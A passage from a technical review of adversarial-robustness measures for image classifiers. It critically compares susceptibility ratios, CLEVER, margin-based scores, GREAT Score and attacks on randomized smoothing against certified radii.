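| 32 | 92.4–135.5 | 2,988–3,257 |
| 64 | 48.7–96.0 | 2,046–3,103 |

In untrained networks, Ψ grows roughly exponentially up to 32 layers, as the analogy predicts, and then falls. In trained networks, it rises quickly, levels off, and again drops at 64 layers. Width makes little difference in either case.

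The ResNets fit the exponential model much worse. Their Ψ values, from shallowest to deepest, are 781.2, 790.7, 854.4, 893.2 and 846.5. The 152-layer network has more than eight times as many layers as the 18-layer one, but its Ψ is only 8% higher. If each layer multiplied differences by e^0.37, as the 18-layer example suggests, 152 layers would enlarge them by a factor of more than 10²⁴. Kent acknowledges that the exponential model is of limited use here. The ratio can still be a useful measurement because it depends only on the input and output, not on how differences grow in between.

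*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard architectures, vulnerability at initialization depends on the number of input values and not on how the layers are arranged. The growth of Ψ with depth in untrained networks also seems to conflict with this result, but both can hold because the proof concerns the gradient of the training loss, while Ψ measures movement of the raw output. Still, given the proof, it is risky to treat a large Ψ in a deep untrained network as evidence of vulnerability.

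Training raised Ψ by factors of about 20 to more than 1,000, although part of the difference may come from replacing noise with photographs. Kent concludes that training makes networks far more sensitive to attack. Some increase is unavoidable in any network that learns to tell classes apart, because its output has to change when the food in the photograph changes. A network that ignored its input would have a Ψ of zero but couldn't tell classes apart.

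### From susceptibility to an estimated radius

A network's decision changes when its output crosses a boundary where two classes have equal logits. If perturbations grow by a factor of Ψ on the way to the output, the distance they must cover at the input should be

estimated radius = (distance from the output to the nearest boundary) / Ψ

Kent illustrates this with five logits: 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. The nearest boundary is where the top two are equal, at 1.35. Both must move by 0.75 while the other three stay fixed, so the root-mean-square distance is √((0.75² + 0.75²)/5) = 0.4743. The paper prints 0.4703, but its final result matches the correct value. With Ψ = 25, the estimated radius is 0.4743/25, or about 0.0190.

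Kent calls this an approximation of the certified robustness radius, but the paper defines that radius as the minimum adversarial distance, which the formula estimates without proving anything.

A proof would need the network's Lipschitz constant instead of Ψ. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes this approach with networks whose constant is at most 1. An appendix by Kent notes that Ψ is an average, whereas the Lipschitz constant is a maximum. An average can't exceed the maximum, so dividing by Ψ always gives a radius at least as large as the one the Lipschitz constant would certify. If Ψ is 25 but some perturbation of the five-logit input grows by a factor of 50 and moves the output directly toward the decision boundary, the decision changes at 0.0095, half the estimated radius.

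A radius can be too large even when sensitivity at the input is measured exactly. Panahi and colleagues analyse two classes of data that form equal round clouds, for which the best boundary is the flat surface midway between them. Let r be a point's distance from that surface, and α a constant that depends on how far apart and how spread out the clouds are. They prove that ideal training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gives the output αr. Its slope is α everywhere, so dividing output by slope gives exactly r. Ideal training with squared error gives the same boundary but a different output, tanh(αr/2), which gets steeper towards the boundary. Dividing this output by its slope at the input therefore gives too large a distance, sinh(αr)/α, which is 3.3 times r when αr = 3.

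The formula can also give a radius that is too small, because it treats all of the output's movement as movement towards the nearest boundary. Kent's figures suggest that this error is large. With 101 classes, a gap of g between the top two logits corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of g/√202, or about g/14, so an image has an estimated radius above 0.01 only if its gap exceeds about 0.14Ψ. Even for the trained network with the lowest Ψ, 577, the gap must exceed about 82, which makes the top class about 10³⁵ times as probable as the second. Few if any images are likely to have such a gap, so the formula predicts that almost none would still be classified correctly under attack at a radius of 0.01 in any of these networks. But Kent reports clear differences in accuracy at that radius, so some images must have been classified correctly. One explanation is that much of the output's movement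 was not towards the rival class. A stronger attack aimed at the boundary might have caused those images to be misclassified too, so the results don't show how far the formula is from the true distance.

### The objection to certified radii

Kent also argues that certified radii are a poor way to compare models, and gives an example of two classifiers that receive the same input under attacks of equal size. The first one's class probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, so its answer stays the same. The second one's change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55, which reverses its answer. Kent writes that the first model is more robust if measured by the radius, but the second is more robust if measured by the change in probabilities, which is 0.1 rather than 0.3. Kent adds that the first model might be so confident only because it has overfitted its training data, in which case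 it would be vulnerable in use despite its large radius.

In this example, the radius predicts accuracy under attack better than the susceptibility ratio does. The first model survived the attack and the second did not, although the first has three times the susceptibility ratio. Susceptibility alone gives the wrong order because it leaves out how far each model was from changing its answer. Kent's own formula for the radius includes that distance. For an attack of size s, the first model starts 0.4 from the boundary and moves 0.3, so its estimated radius is 0.4/(0.3/s) = 1.33s. The second starts 0.05 away and moves 0.1, so its estimated radius is 0.5s. The formula correctly predicts that the attack breaks only the second model. However, one attack cannot establish either model's certified radius, since the first model might still fail against a different perturbation of the same size.

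The point about overfitting is stronger. A radius depends on both a network's sensitivity and its confidence, so unjustified confidence can enlarge it. Measuring certified accuracy on unseen labelled images partly solves this, because a confident wrong answer counts as an error whatever its radius, but it doesn't help if the test images differ from those the network is used on. The susceptibility ratio is also useful for diagnosing why a network is fragile, and it applies to tasks without classes, such as generating images, where a decision-based radius has no meaning. Neither advantage makes it a better predictor of a classifier's accuracy under attack.

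### How much evidence the correlation provides

Kent plots Ψ against accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.01, fits a straight line and reports a correlation of −0.911. The paper doesn't state how many networks the plot contains. According to the text, the plot shows all the custom architectures, which would make 24 networks (six depths times four widths), but the figure number given there belongs to a different plot.

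Fisher's transformation gives a confidence interval for a correlation r from n independent pairs. It converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of size 0.911, z is 1.53. With 24 independent networks, the 95% interval for the size of the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.96.

But the 24 networks are not independent data points, because networks of equal depth have very similar Ψ values. A calculation from the published values shows that depth accounts for 94% of the variance in Ψ, and the four two-layer networks contribute more than half of it. If accuracy under attack clusters by depth as strongly, the 24 networks provide about as much information as six or seven independent ones. With six, the interval for the correlation's magnitude runs from 0.38 to 0.99, which excludes zero but ranges from weak to almost perfect.

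The clustering also means that depth could explain the correlation. Ψ has a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of layers, so anything else that changes with depth and affects robustness would produce a similar plot. Kent does not report how well the number of layers predicts accuracy by itself. The 64-layer networks could help separate the two explanations, because all but one have a lower Ψ than every 32-layer network. If Ψ matters more than depth, they should be more accurate under attack than the 32-layer networks, but the single correlation does not show whether they were.

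The ResNets provide the best evidence that Ψ captures something beyond depth. Kent observes that their accuracy falls with attack radius in much the same way as that of a two-layer custom network with a Ψ of 579. Based on depth alone, we would expect the ResNets to behave like the deepest custom networks, whose Ψ is three or four times as high as theirs. However, this evidence comes from comparing curves by eye across two families of networks, and the skip connections in ResNets could affect both Ψ and accuracy.

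Among the ResNets, Kent found only a minor correspondence between higher Ψ and lower accuracy. This is weak evidence either way, because their Ψ values span only 14% and small measurement errors could easily change the order. The experiment therefore offers little support for using Ψ to choose between similar networks, which is where a score that takes little compute would be most useful. The wide range among the custom networks makes a strong correlation easier to obtain, and correlations from one pool of models may not hold in another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced a correlation of 0.65 between robustness to attacks and robustness to image corruptions in a pool of similar models, then found no significant correlation in a broad and diverse one.

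### One attack on both sides of the comparison

Both Ψ and accuracy under attack come from the same five-step attack. If gradient masking makes that attack fail on a network, the output hardly moves, which lowers Ψ, and the answers stay correct, which raises accuracy. The network would then fit the downward trend even if a better attack could fool it on every image. Masking could therefore strengthen the correlation even if Ψ were unrelated to true robustness.

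None of this shows that masking occurred in Kent's networks, which had ordinary training and no special defence. But Kent's attack takes five steps that only push the output away from its starting point, so it is a much weaker test than a usual PGD evaluation or AutoAttack. The measured accuracy could be far higher than it would be under those attacks, and the gap could vary between networks. Kent leaves the relation to other attacks to future work and promises a notebook with the code once review is complete. No notebook, published review or independent replication seems to have appeared.

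The choice of images also makes this measure differ from ordinary accuracy under attack. Every network classified all the selected images correctly before the attack, which removes differences in initial accuracy that would matter on a full test set. For example, a shallow network might classify 50% of images correctly and keep 80% of those answers under attack, while a deeper one classifies 80% correctly and keeps 60% of those. If the same rates hold on images that both classify correctly, the shallow network does better there, but its accuracy under attack over the full test set is 40%, compared with 48% for the deeper one. Deeper custom networks had both higher accuracy and, up to 32 layers, higher Ψ, so the correlation could be much weaker on a full test set. The selection also depends on the weakest network in the pool, since an image that it misclassifies is excluded for all the others.

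### Sensitivity without margins

Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes no decision, but it multiplies Ψ by ten. Two networks with identical accuracy under every possible attack can therefore have Ψ values that differ by any factor. The estimated radius stays the same because the distance to the boundary grows by the same factor as Ψ, and the two cancel. The estimated radius is thus a more sensible score for comparing networks, but the correlation of −0.911 is for Ψ alone.

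*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) reports a small experiment showing that training can produce a similar effect, lowering sensitivity inside a network with little change to its decisions. Kuehn and Wöhrer trained networks with a continuously changing internal state to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Penalizing large Lyapunov exponents over the whole process lowered the exponents almost equally everywhere, but the classifications stayed nearly the same because the final layer adjusted to compensate. Penalizing them over only the early part of the process widened the zone of low confidence between the classes, which Kuehn and Wöhrer take as an improvement in robustness. Their exponents exclude the final layer, whereas Kent's ratio Ψ includes it, so the final layer's compensation would affect Ψ but not their exponents.

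Margins matter just as much within a single network. In the cross-entropy case that Panahi and colleagues solved, sensitivity is the same at every point, so it can't be used to distinguish an input beside the boundary from one far away. Sensitivity need not be highest at the boundary, either. For three equally spaced classes, they prove that the probabilities respond less strongly at some parts of the boundary than just to either side of it. This happens where the third class is almost as probable as the two tied ones.

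If m is a network's typical distance to the boundary at the output, the estimated radius is m/Ψ, so Ψ alone ranks networks well if m varies proportionally much less than Ψ does. That may be roughly true of custom networks that share a design and a training procedure, which would help to explain Kent's result. Training for robustness can change both quantities. Suppose an ordinary network has a Ψ of 2,000 and an m of 1, for an estimated radius of 0.0005. If robust training lowers Ψ to 1,000 and m to 0.4, the estimated radius falls to 0.0004, and ranking by Ψ wrongly puts the second network ahead. Kent tested no adversarially trained or certifiably trained networks, so the correlation provides no evidence about how Ψ ranks models built to withstand attacks.

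## Scores that estimate a radius without proving it

Dividing a classifier's margin by a proven limit on its slope gives a certified radius, but for deep networks that limit is often so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Several scores therefore replace the limit with an estimate or use the margin alone. They take much less computation than a proof and work on large networks. However, they are not guaranteed lower bounds on the minimum adversarial distance, so their value depends on how well they match the results of attacks.

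### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

The best-known score of this kind is CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, which Weng and colleagues proposed. Let g(x) again be the logit of the chosen class minus that of a rival. Within a ball of radius R around the image, the local Lipschitz constant of g is the largest size that its gradient reaches. Finding this maximum exactly is infeasible, so CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

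1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep only the largest gradient size.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point, â, as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Report g(x)/â, or R if that is smaller.

For an attack that may aim at any wrong class, CLEVER repeats the procedure for every rival and takes the lowest result.

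Step 3 relies on a theorem about the maximum of many independent draws. As the number of draws grows, the suitably rescaled maximum can settle only into one of three families of distributions. The reverse Weibull family is the one with a finite upper limit:

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a

Here a is the upper limit, and b and c set the spread and shape. The fitted a lies above every maximum in the sample, so it allows for slopes somewhat steeper than any sampled. If the margin is 3, the steepest sampled slope is 9.5 and the fitted limit is 10, the score is 3/10, or 0.3. But if the ball also contains a small region with a slope of 20 that the samples missed, a proof could support a radius of only 0.15.

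Weng and colleagues tested the fit and found the maxima compatible with a reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images in every setting. This supports using that distribution for the sampled slopes, but the test can't detect regions that the sampling missed. In high dimensions, these include the area close to the image. Weng and colleagues sampled within a radius of R = 5. In a ball of that radius with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the share of the volume within 4.9 of the centre is 0.98 to the power of 3,072, or about 10⁻²⁷. Almost all uniform samples therefore lie about 5 from the image under the ℓ2 norm, while attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks succeeded at average distances below 0.3.

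### CLEVER compared with attack distances

Weng and colleagues compared the score with two attacks on 11 networks: four each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three for ImageNet. They used the Carlini-Wagner (CW) ℓ2 attack and an iterated gradient-sign attack, the latter mainly for ℓ∞ distances. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so each network has an average attack distance. The table gives the ℓ2 results for attacks that may aim at any wrong class, on 100 test images per dataset. MLP is a network with one hidden layer, and CNN is a seven-layer convolutional network. The other two networks are versions of the CNN with a defence, either distillation, which retrains the network on softened labels, or a bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output.

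| Network | CW distance | CLEVER score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.113 | 0.819 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, CNN | 1.500 | 0.721 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 0.253 | 0.219 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.195 | 0.072 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 3.5 |

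Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER matches the robustness that attacks indicate, but they give no correlation. The rank correlation calculated from the table is 0.90 across all eight networks. Much of this comes from MNIST networks having larger distances than CIFAR-10 networks by either measure. The correlation is 0.4 within MNIST and 0.8 within CIFAR-10, each from only four networks. The bounded ReLU raised the MNIST network's score from 0.721 to 0.833 but lowered its CW distance from 1.500 to 1.337. On the three ImageNet networks, with a random wrong class as the target, CLEVER and the CW attack rank the networks in opposite order, although the CW distances differ by less than 9%.

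A true lower bound can never exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds. CLEVER scores exceeded it on 15% to 25% of the images for Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet networks, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. The excess was larger for the CIFAR-10 MLP when the target was the runner-up class, which is usually the easiest to reach. The average score was 0.599, while the attack distance was only 0.262. For the least likely class, the score was nearly the same (0.620), but the attack distance was about four times as large.

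### The dispute over gradient masking

CLEVER's dependence on gradients led to an objection within months. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argues that an "estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructs a case in which the estimate fails completely. Take an undefended network g and round every pixel before it enters the network, using the staircase function

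h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

which rounds up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, this leaves ordinary 8-bit images unchanged, so the network g(h(x)) makes the same decisions on them and remains easy to fool. But a staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random sample hits a jump with probability zero. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, CLEVER treats the network as constant, and the score takes its highest possible value, R.

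CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz continuous functions, which excludes a staircase with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the ramps can be made narrow enough that samples are arbitrarily unlikely to land on one. For a CIFAR-10 image the ramps have to be extremely narrow, because 512,000 samples of 3,072 pixels contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, any of which could land on a ramp. If one does, the score becomes too low instead of too high. A ramp that covers a billionth of a step is a billion times steeper than the original line, so the estimated slope is enormous and the score falls almost to zero. The same network can therefore score near the maximum or near zero, depending on chance.

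Goodfellow adds that the problem can arise without a deliberate staircase. Because computers round numbers to a finite number of digits, a unit with an S-shaped response can saturate until its computed gradient is exactly zero. CLEVER doesn't flag this, so a user can't tell from a high score whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished. Goodfellow bases the argument on the construction and reports no experiment.

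Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for people with full access to the network. It uses logits, so it avoids the saturation that occurs when a network converts them into probabilities. It also samples many points, so it is likely to escape a small region of misleading gradients around the image. For staircases, they used backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique from the attack literature. It applies the rounding function h when computing the output but treats h as the identity when computing the gradient, which works because h(x) is close to x.

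Weng and colleagues tested the remedy on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 random images, skipping those it misclassified. One version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG file. Both transformations lowered the score by 19% to 28%, depending on the target class, and they conclude that neither adds real robustness. They give only one set of CW distances for these images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower scores match the distances found by attacking the transformed networks.

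The reply addresses the staircase example but not the objection that CLEVER can fail without warning. Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. To apply the remedy, someone must identify the layer that hides the gradient and choose a substitute, as an attacker must do to break such a defence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the degree of gradient masking directly, which would provide the warning that CLEVER lacks. Otherwise, masking can inflate both CLEVER and the attack distance it is checked against, unnoticed. Kent's test of the susceptibility ratio has the same weakness.

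### Ranking inputs by loss or margin alone

Estimating the slope may be unnecessary within a single network. If the slope is similar around every image, the margin alone ranks the images correctly.

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, start from logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, where the relation is exact. With two classes, an image at distance r from the boundary has a logit margin of ‖β‖r, where β is the difference between the two classes' weights. Its cross-entropy loss is ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−‖β‖r)), and solving for r gives

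r = −ln(e^ℓ − 1)/‖β‖

The numerator recovers the logit margin from the loss. With ten classes, the loss determines the margin only to within ln 9, or about 2.2, because the loss also depends on the logits of the other eight classes.

For a ten-class logistic regression on 100 MNIST images, a linear fit to this transformed loss explained 93% of the variance in the estimated radius. Giraudon and colleagues report that the radius also grew linearly with the transformed loss for LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, apart from some outliers, but they give no such figure for either network.

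These radii came from a random search rather than an attack. For each perturbation size, the program tried up to 5,000 random directions, and if one changed the decision, it halved the size and tried again. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the best of 5,000 random directions typically has only about 13% of its length perpendicular to a flat boundary, so the search needs a perturbation seven or eight times as large as the minimum. For a linear classifier, this factor is nearly the same for every image, which leaves the correlation intact. For a deep network with curved boundaries, it may vary from image to image, in which case a good fit to these radii would be weak evidence about distances under attack.

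The loss also can't be used to compare networks. Giraudon and colleagues measured the average ratio of radius to transformed loss for two CIFAR-10 networks, using 60 images. The ratio was 0.25 for a network with ordinary training and 1.49 for an adversarially trained one, so the same loss can correspond to a radius about six times as large in the adversarially trained network.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test, using a real attack, in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They call a network margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins always have larger minimum adversarial distances. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation size ε, some cut-off on the margin separates the images that are vulnerable at ε from the rest.

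Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely 32 robustly trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 satisfy it. Most were from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. For all 10,000 test images, they estimated the ℓ∞ distance with FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack. To check these estimates, they compared the share of correctly classified images with a FAB distance above 8/255 with accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

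Kendall's τ measures how closely the order of images by margin matches their order by distance. It is the share of image pairs that both measures order the same way minus the share that they order differently. For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so margin and distance agreed on 84% to 93% of pairs. A margin cut-off that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also wrongly flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. The margin is therefore accurate enough to choose which images deserve a proof or a stronger attack, and computing it takes a single run of the network per image.

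The two exceptions had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of cut-off flagged about 83% of their robust images. Neither network was weak, and the one with a τ of 0.43 had 63.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Both were trained with methods designed to directly increase the distance to the decision boundary. Two cases can't establish that the training methods were the cause, but they show that a network can gain distance without a matching gain in logit margin.

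A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee margin consistency either. It limits how large the margin can be at a given distance but sets no minimum, so an image far from the boundary can still have a tiny margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that ranking images by margin matches ranking them by distance when the layers before the final one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. In their measurements, the last-hidden-layer distance between an image and its nearest adversarial copy correlated with both the input distance and the logit margin.

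For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network on that hidden layer to predict distance, using FAB distances for 5,000 training images. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, so the hidden layer contained information about distance that the logits had lost. Attack results can also supply the scale that a margin lacks. Ngnawé and colleagues report that attacking a small subset of the test set is enough to estimate a margin-consistent network's accuracy under attack. The margin alone doesn't rank networks, and the networks' τ values were unrelated to their accuracy under attack. The results are for ordinary test images. Someone who knew about the cut-off could look for vulnerable images with large margins, a problem the paper leaves to future research.

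### Ranking models without attacking them

To compare models, a score has to put their margins on a common scale. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, do this by using outputs between 0 and 1 instead of logits. An image generator produces 500 images of known classes. Each image scores

√(π/2) · max(p_right − p_rival, 0)

where p_right is the model's output for the right class and p_rival is its highest output for any other. The model's GREAT Score is the average. No attack or gradient is needed, and the calculation was 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same images.

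Li and colleagues ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by score and compared that ranking with the leaderboard's accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5. They report a rank correlation of 0.66, although the correlation calculated from their printed scores is 0.62. Two models from the same research group had the highest scores, 0.583 and 0.569, but were seventh and thirteenth on the leaderboard. Another model scored only 0.124 but was tenth. The correlation for ImageNet was 0.8, but it was based on only five models, too few to mean much.

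Agreement was weaker when Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the generated images, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation with average CW distances on those images was 0.38, based on the published figures. The score and the attacks used the same images, so a difference in images can't explain these disagreements.

Calibrating the score raised its correlation with the leaderboard to 0.90. Calibration adjusts a temperature, a number that controls how sharply the output layer separates high logits from low ones, until the ranking best matches the CW distances of the same models. The 0.90 therefore depends on an attack. CW distances alone have a correlation of about 0.75 with the leaderboard, so combining them with the score improved the correlation here, but Li and colleagues chose the temperature using the same models they then ranked. A fair test would choose the temperature using some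 models and rank others.

Li and colleagues call the score a certified lower bound on the average minimum distance, but their proof doesn't establish this. It relies on a theorem that limits how fast an average over Gaussian noise changes when the centre of the noise shifts. The noise is the image generator's random input, but the proof applies the limit to changes in the finished image, which the theorem doesn't cover.

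Multiplying all logits by a large constant can make the bound fail. It changes no decision, but it pushes the top class's probability towards 1 and all others towards 0, so every correctly classified image scores close to √(π/2), or about 1.25. CW attacks fooled Weng and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of 0.195, so 1.25 cannot be a lower bound for such a network. In Li and colleagues' experiments, calibration alone raised the score of the leaderboard's top model from 0.507 to 1.216.

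The score therefore measures confidence, which predicts robustness only if the same confidence corresponds to a similar distance from the decision boundary in each model compared. Li and colleagues excluded models with zero accuracy under attack, so all 17 CIFAR-10 models had some robustness at the tested perturbation size. The reported correlations don't show how the score would rank an ordinary network, which can be very confident but have almost no robustness.

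Robustified intensity is also a measure for comparing models, but it is calculated during training. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, define it as the largest gradient of the loss during adversarial training divided by the largest during ordinary training. These gradients measure how the loss changes with the network's weights, not with the pixels. He and colleagues compute the ratio at regular intervals during training and average the values, giving more weight to large ones.

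He and colleagues trained one architecture in 48 settings, covering CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two norms, and attack sizes from zero to 10/255 for ℓ∞ or 300/255 for ℓ2. The attack was PGD with eight steps. Intensity rose with the size of the attack used in training, which they call the "radius" but which is not a certified radius. Accuracy on attacked images rose with intensity. They fitted curves to the results but did not give a correlation coefficient.

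The attack size could explain both trends, because training against larger perturbations changes the gradients and also makes a network more robust. A test of whether intensity adds information would have to vary it at a fixed attack size and check whether accuracy under attack still changed with it. Using intensity as a substitute for an attack also takes a lot of computation, since it requires a complete adversarial training run (about 50 hours in these experiments) and an ordinary one for comparison (about 7.5 hours).

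### Radii as confidence scores and learned radii

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses estimated radii to decide whether to trust an individual answer. It builds on Franco and colleagues' finding that wrong answers tend to have small certified radii. The fast version of the estimate computes a single gradient, takes a tiny step in that direction, and measures how much each logit changes. It then calculates the distance at which another class would overtake the chosen one, on the assumption that the logits keep changing at the same rate. This was 46.5 times faster than standard distance-finding attacks and detected mistakes about as well. Yan and Weng found that detection depends little on how accurate the radius is, so detecting mistakes well doesn't show that the estimate measures distance accurately.

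In one of their experiments, adversarial training increased the estimated radii without making them better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Training an 18-layer ResNet with a very small attack size of 0.001 raised the median estimated ℓ∞ radius from 0.00089 to 0.00334 for correct answers and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for wrong ones. The probability that a correct answer has a larger radius than a wrong one barely changed, from 0.829 to 0.825. Because both groups had moved away from the boundary, the training method they propose pushes correctly classified images away from it and pulls misclassified ones towards it.

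These experiments use the estimated radius to detect mistakes on ordinary images. They use gradient attacks only to estimate that radius, so the detection results don't measure accuracy under attack. Such a detector may well miss an attacked image, because an attack that keeps raising the loss can push the image far into the wrong class's region, where its estimated radius is large.

Learned estimators address the cost of randomized smoothing, which needs thousands of noisy copies of each image to estimate the winning label's probability p. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the outcome of this vote from the clean image in one run. The surrogate can be overconfident, so they compare its predictions q with lower limits for p from real noisy votes on held-out images. From the differences they choose a safety deduction δ large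 enough to cover nearly all of them. The calibrated radius is

σΦ⁻¹(q − δ)

For example, with σ = 0.5 and q = 0.97, the radius would be 0.94 without a deduction. A deduction of δ = 0.05 lowers it to 0.70. Park and colleagues report certified accuracies within 0.84 percentage points of those from ordinary sampling. One run of the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 noisy runs, and after about 100,000 images this saves more computation than the initial sampling and training used.

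This radius has a guarantee, but a weaker one than in ordinary smoothing. Cohen and colleagues control the risk of error separately for each image by drawing fresh noise, whereas calibration controls it only on average over new images from the same source as the held-out ones. If an attacker alters the image before it reaches the surrogate, the image no longer comes from that source, and q could exceed p by much more than δ.

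Also, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, but the system returns the surrogate's prediction. Suppose both label a clean image "cat", with a calibrated radius of 0.70, and an attacker moves the image by 0.3. The smoothed classifier still labels it "cat" if the radius is valid, but the proof doesn't rule out the surrogate labelling it "dog". Park and colleagues focus their evaluation on certified accuracy, inflated radii near the decision boundary, and the amount of computation required. None of these measures the surrogate's accuracy under attack, which would require attacking the surrogate directly.

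## Attacks on randomized smoothing compared with its certified radii

Randomized smoothing works with networks far too large for most verifiers, so researchers can compare its certified radii with attacks on models of realistic size. The results vary widely. On ImageNet, an attack with full access to the network found adversarial inputs within twice the certified radius for about half of the images. Three attacks that used only the returned labels needed perturbations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii.

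### Attacking the vote

To fool a smoothed classifier, an attacker has to change its majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues tried this with PGD on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps. They attacked only correctly classified images for which they could certify a radius R. They found an adversarial input within 1.5R for 17% of these images and within 2R for 53%, so the certified radius was at least half the minimum adversarial distance for at least 53% of them. A stronger attack could show this for more images.

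Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack did not pursue the attacker's real goal, which left room for a stronger attack. Let q be the probability that the base network gives the right label on one noisy copy of the input. Their attack increases the average of −ln q over the copies, and a few copies with very small q can dominate this average. SmoothAdv, the attack introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), instead increases −ln of the average q.

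Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies. One perturbation gives q values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, and another gives 0.4 on every copy. The average of −ln q is 3.14 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the earlier attack selects the first, although two of the three copies still vote for the right label. SmoothAdv selects the second because its average probability of the right label is lower (0.40 compared with 0.60), and all three copies then vote for the wrong label.

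SmoothAdv did worse than ordinary PGD on the base network when it used one noisy copy of the input per step. It improved as the number of copies rose to 128, and Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain beyond that. They also tried a version that needs only the network's outputs and estimates the gradient by weighting each noise vector by the output it produces. The estimate is correct on average, but the attack was weak, and they suspect this is because the estimates vary too much from sample to sample.

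### The gap at several radii

Salman and colleagues ran SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and plotted accuracy under attack beside certified accuracy. They don't list the attacked values, but another of their results limits how high these can be. They trained new classifiers on SmoothAdv examples and report that the certified accuracy of the new classifiers exceeds the accuracy under attack of the old ones. If this holds at every radius they plotted, the new certified accuracies are a ceiling on the old attacked accuracies:

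| ℓ2 radius | Old classifiers, certified | Ceiling on their accuracy under attack | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 16 points |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 16 points |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 11 points |

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is moderate in percentage points, but it could be large relative to certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack is at most 1.2 times certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, but it could be 2.6 times certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0. The same comparison shows that the best new classifier is more robust than every old one at each radius.

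These figures don't show how the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack changes with the noise level σ. At every radius, each curve takes the best result from four noise levels (0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0). The best level for certified accuracy may not be the best under attack, so the plotted gap may be between two different classifiers.

The certified accuracies for separate noise levels do reveal one effect of σ. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 43% at a radius of 0.5 and 27% at 0.75, then zero at 1.0. The sudden drop comes from the finite number of noisy copies. If all n copies receive the same label, the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues can certify with an error risk of α is

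σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest radius any image can receive is 3.81σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25 and 0.46 when σ = 0.12. This limit applies however robust the classifier is around the image, so all the accuracy that remains under attack beyond it counts as slack.

### Attacks that see only labels

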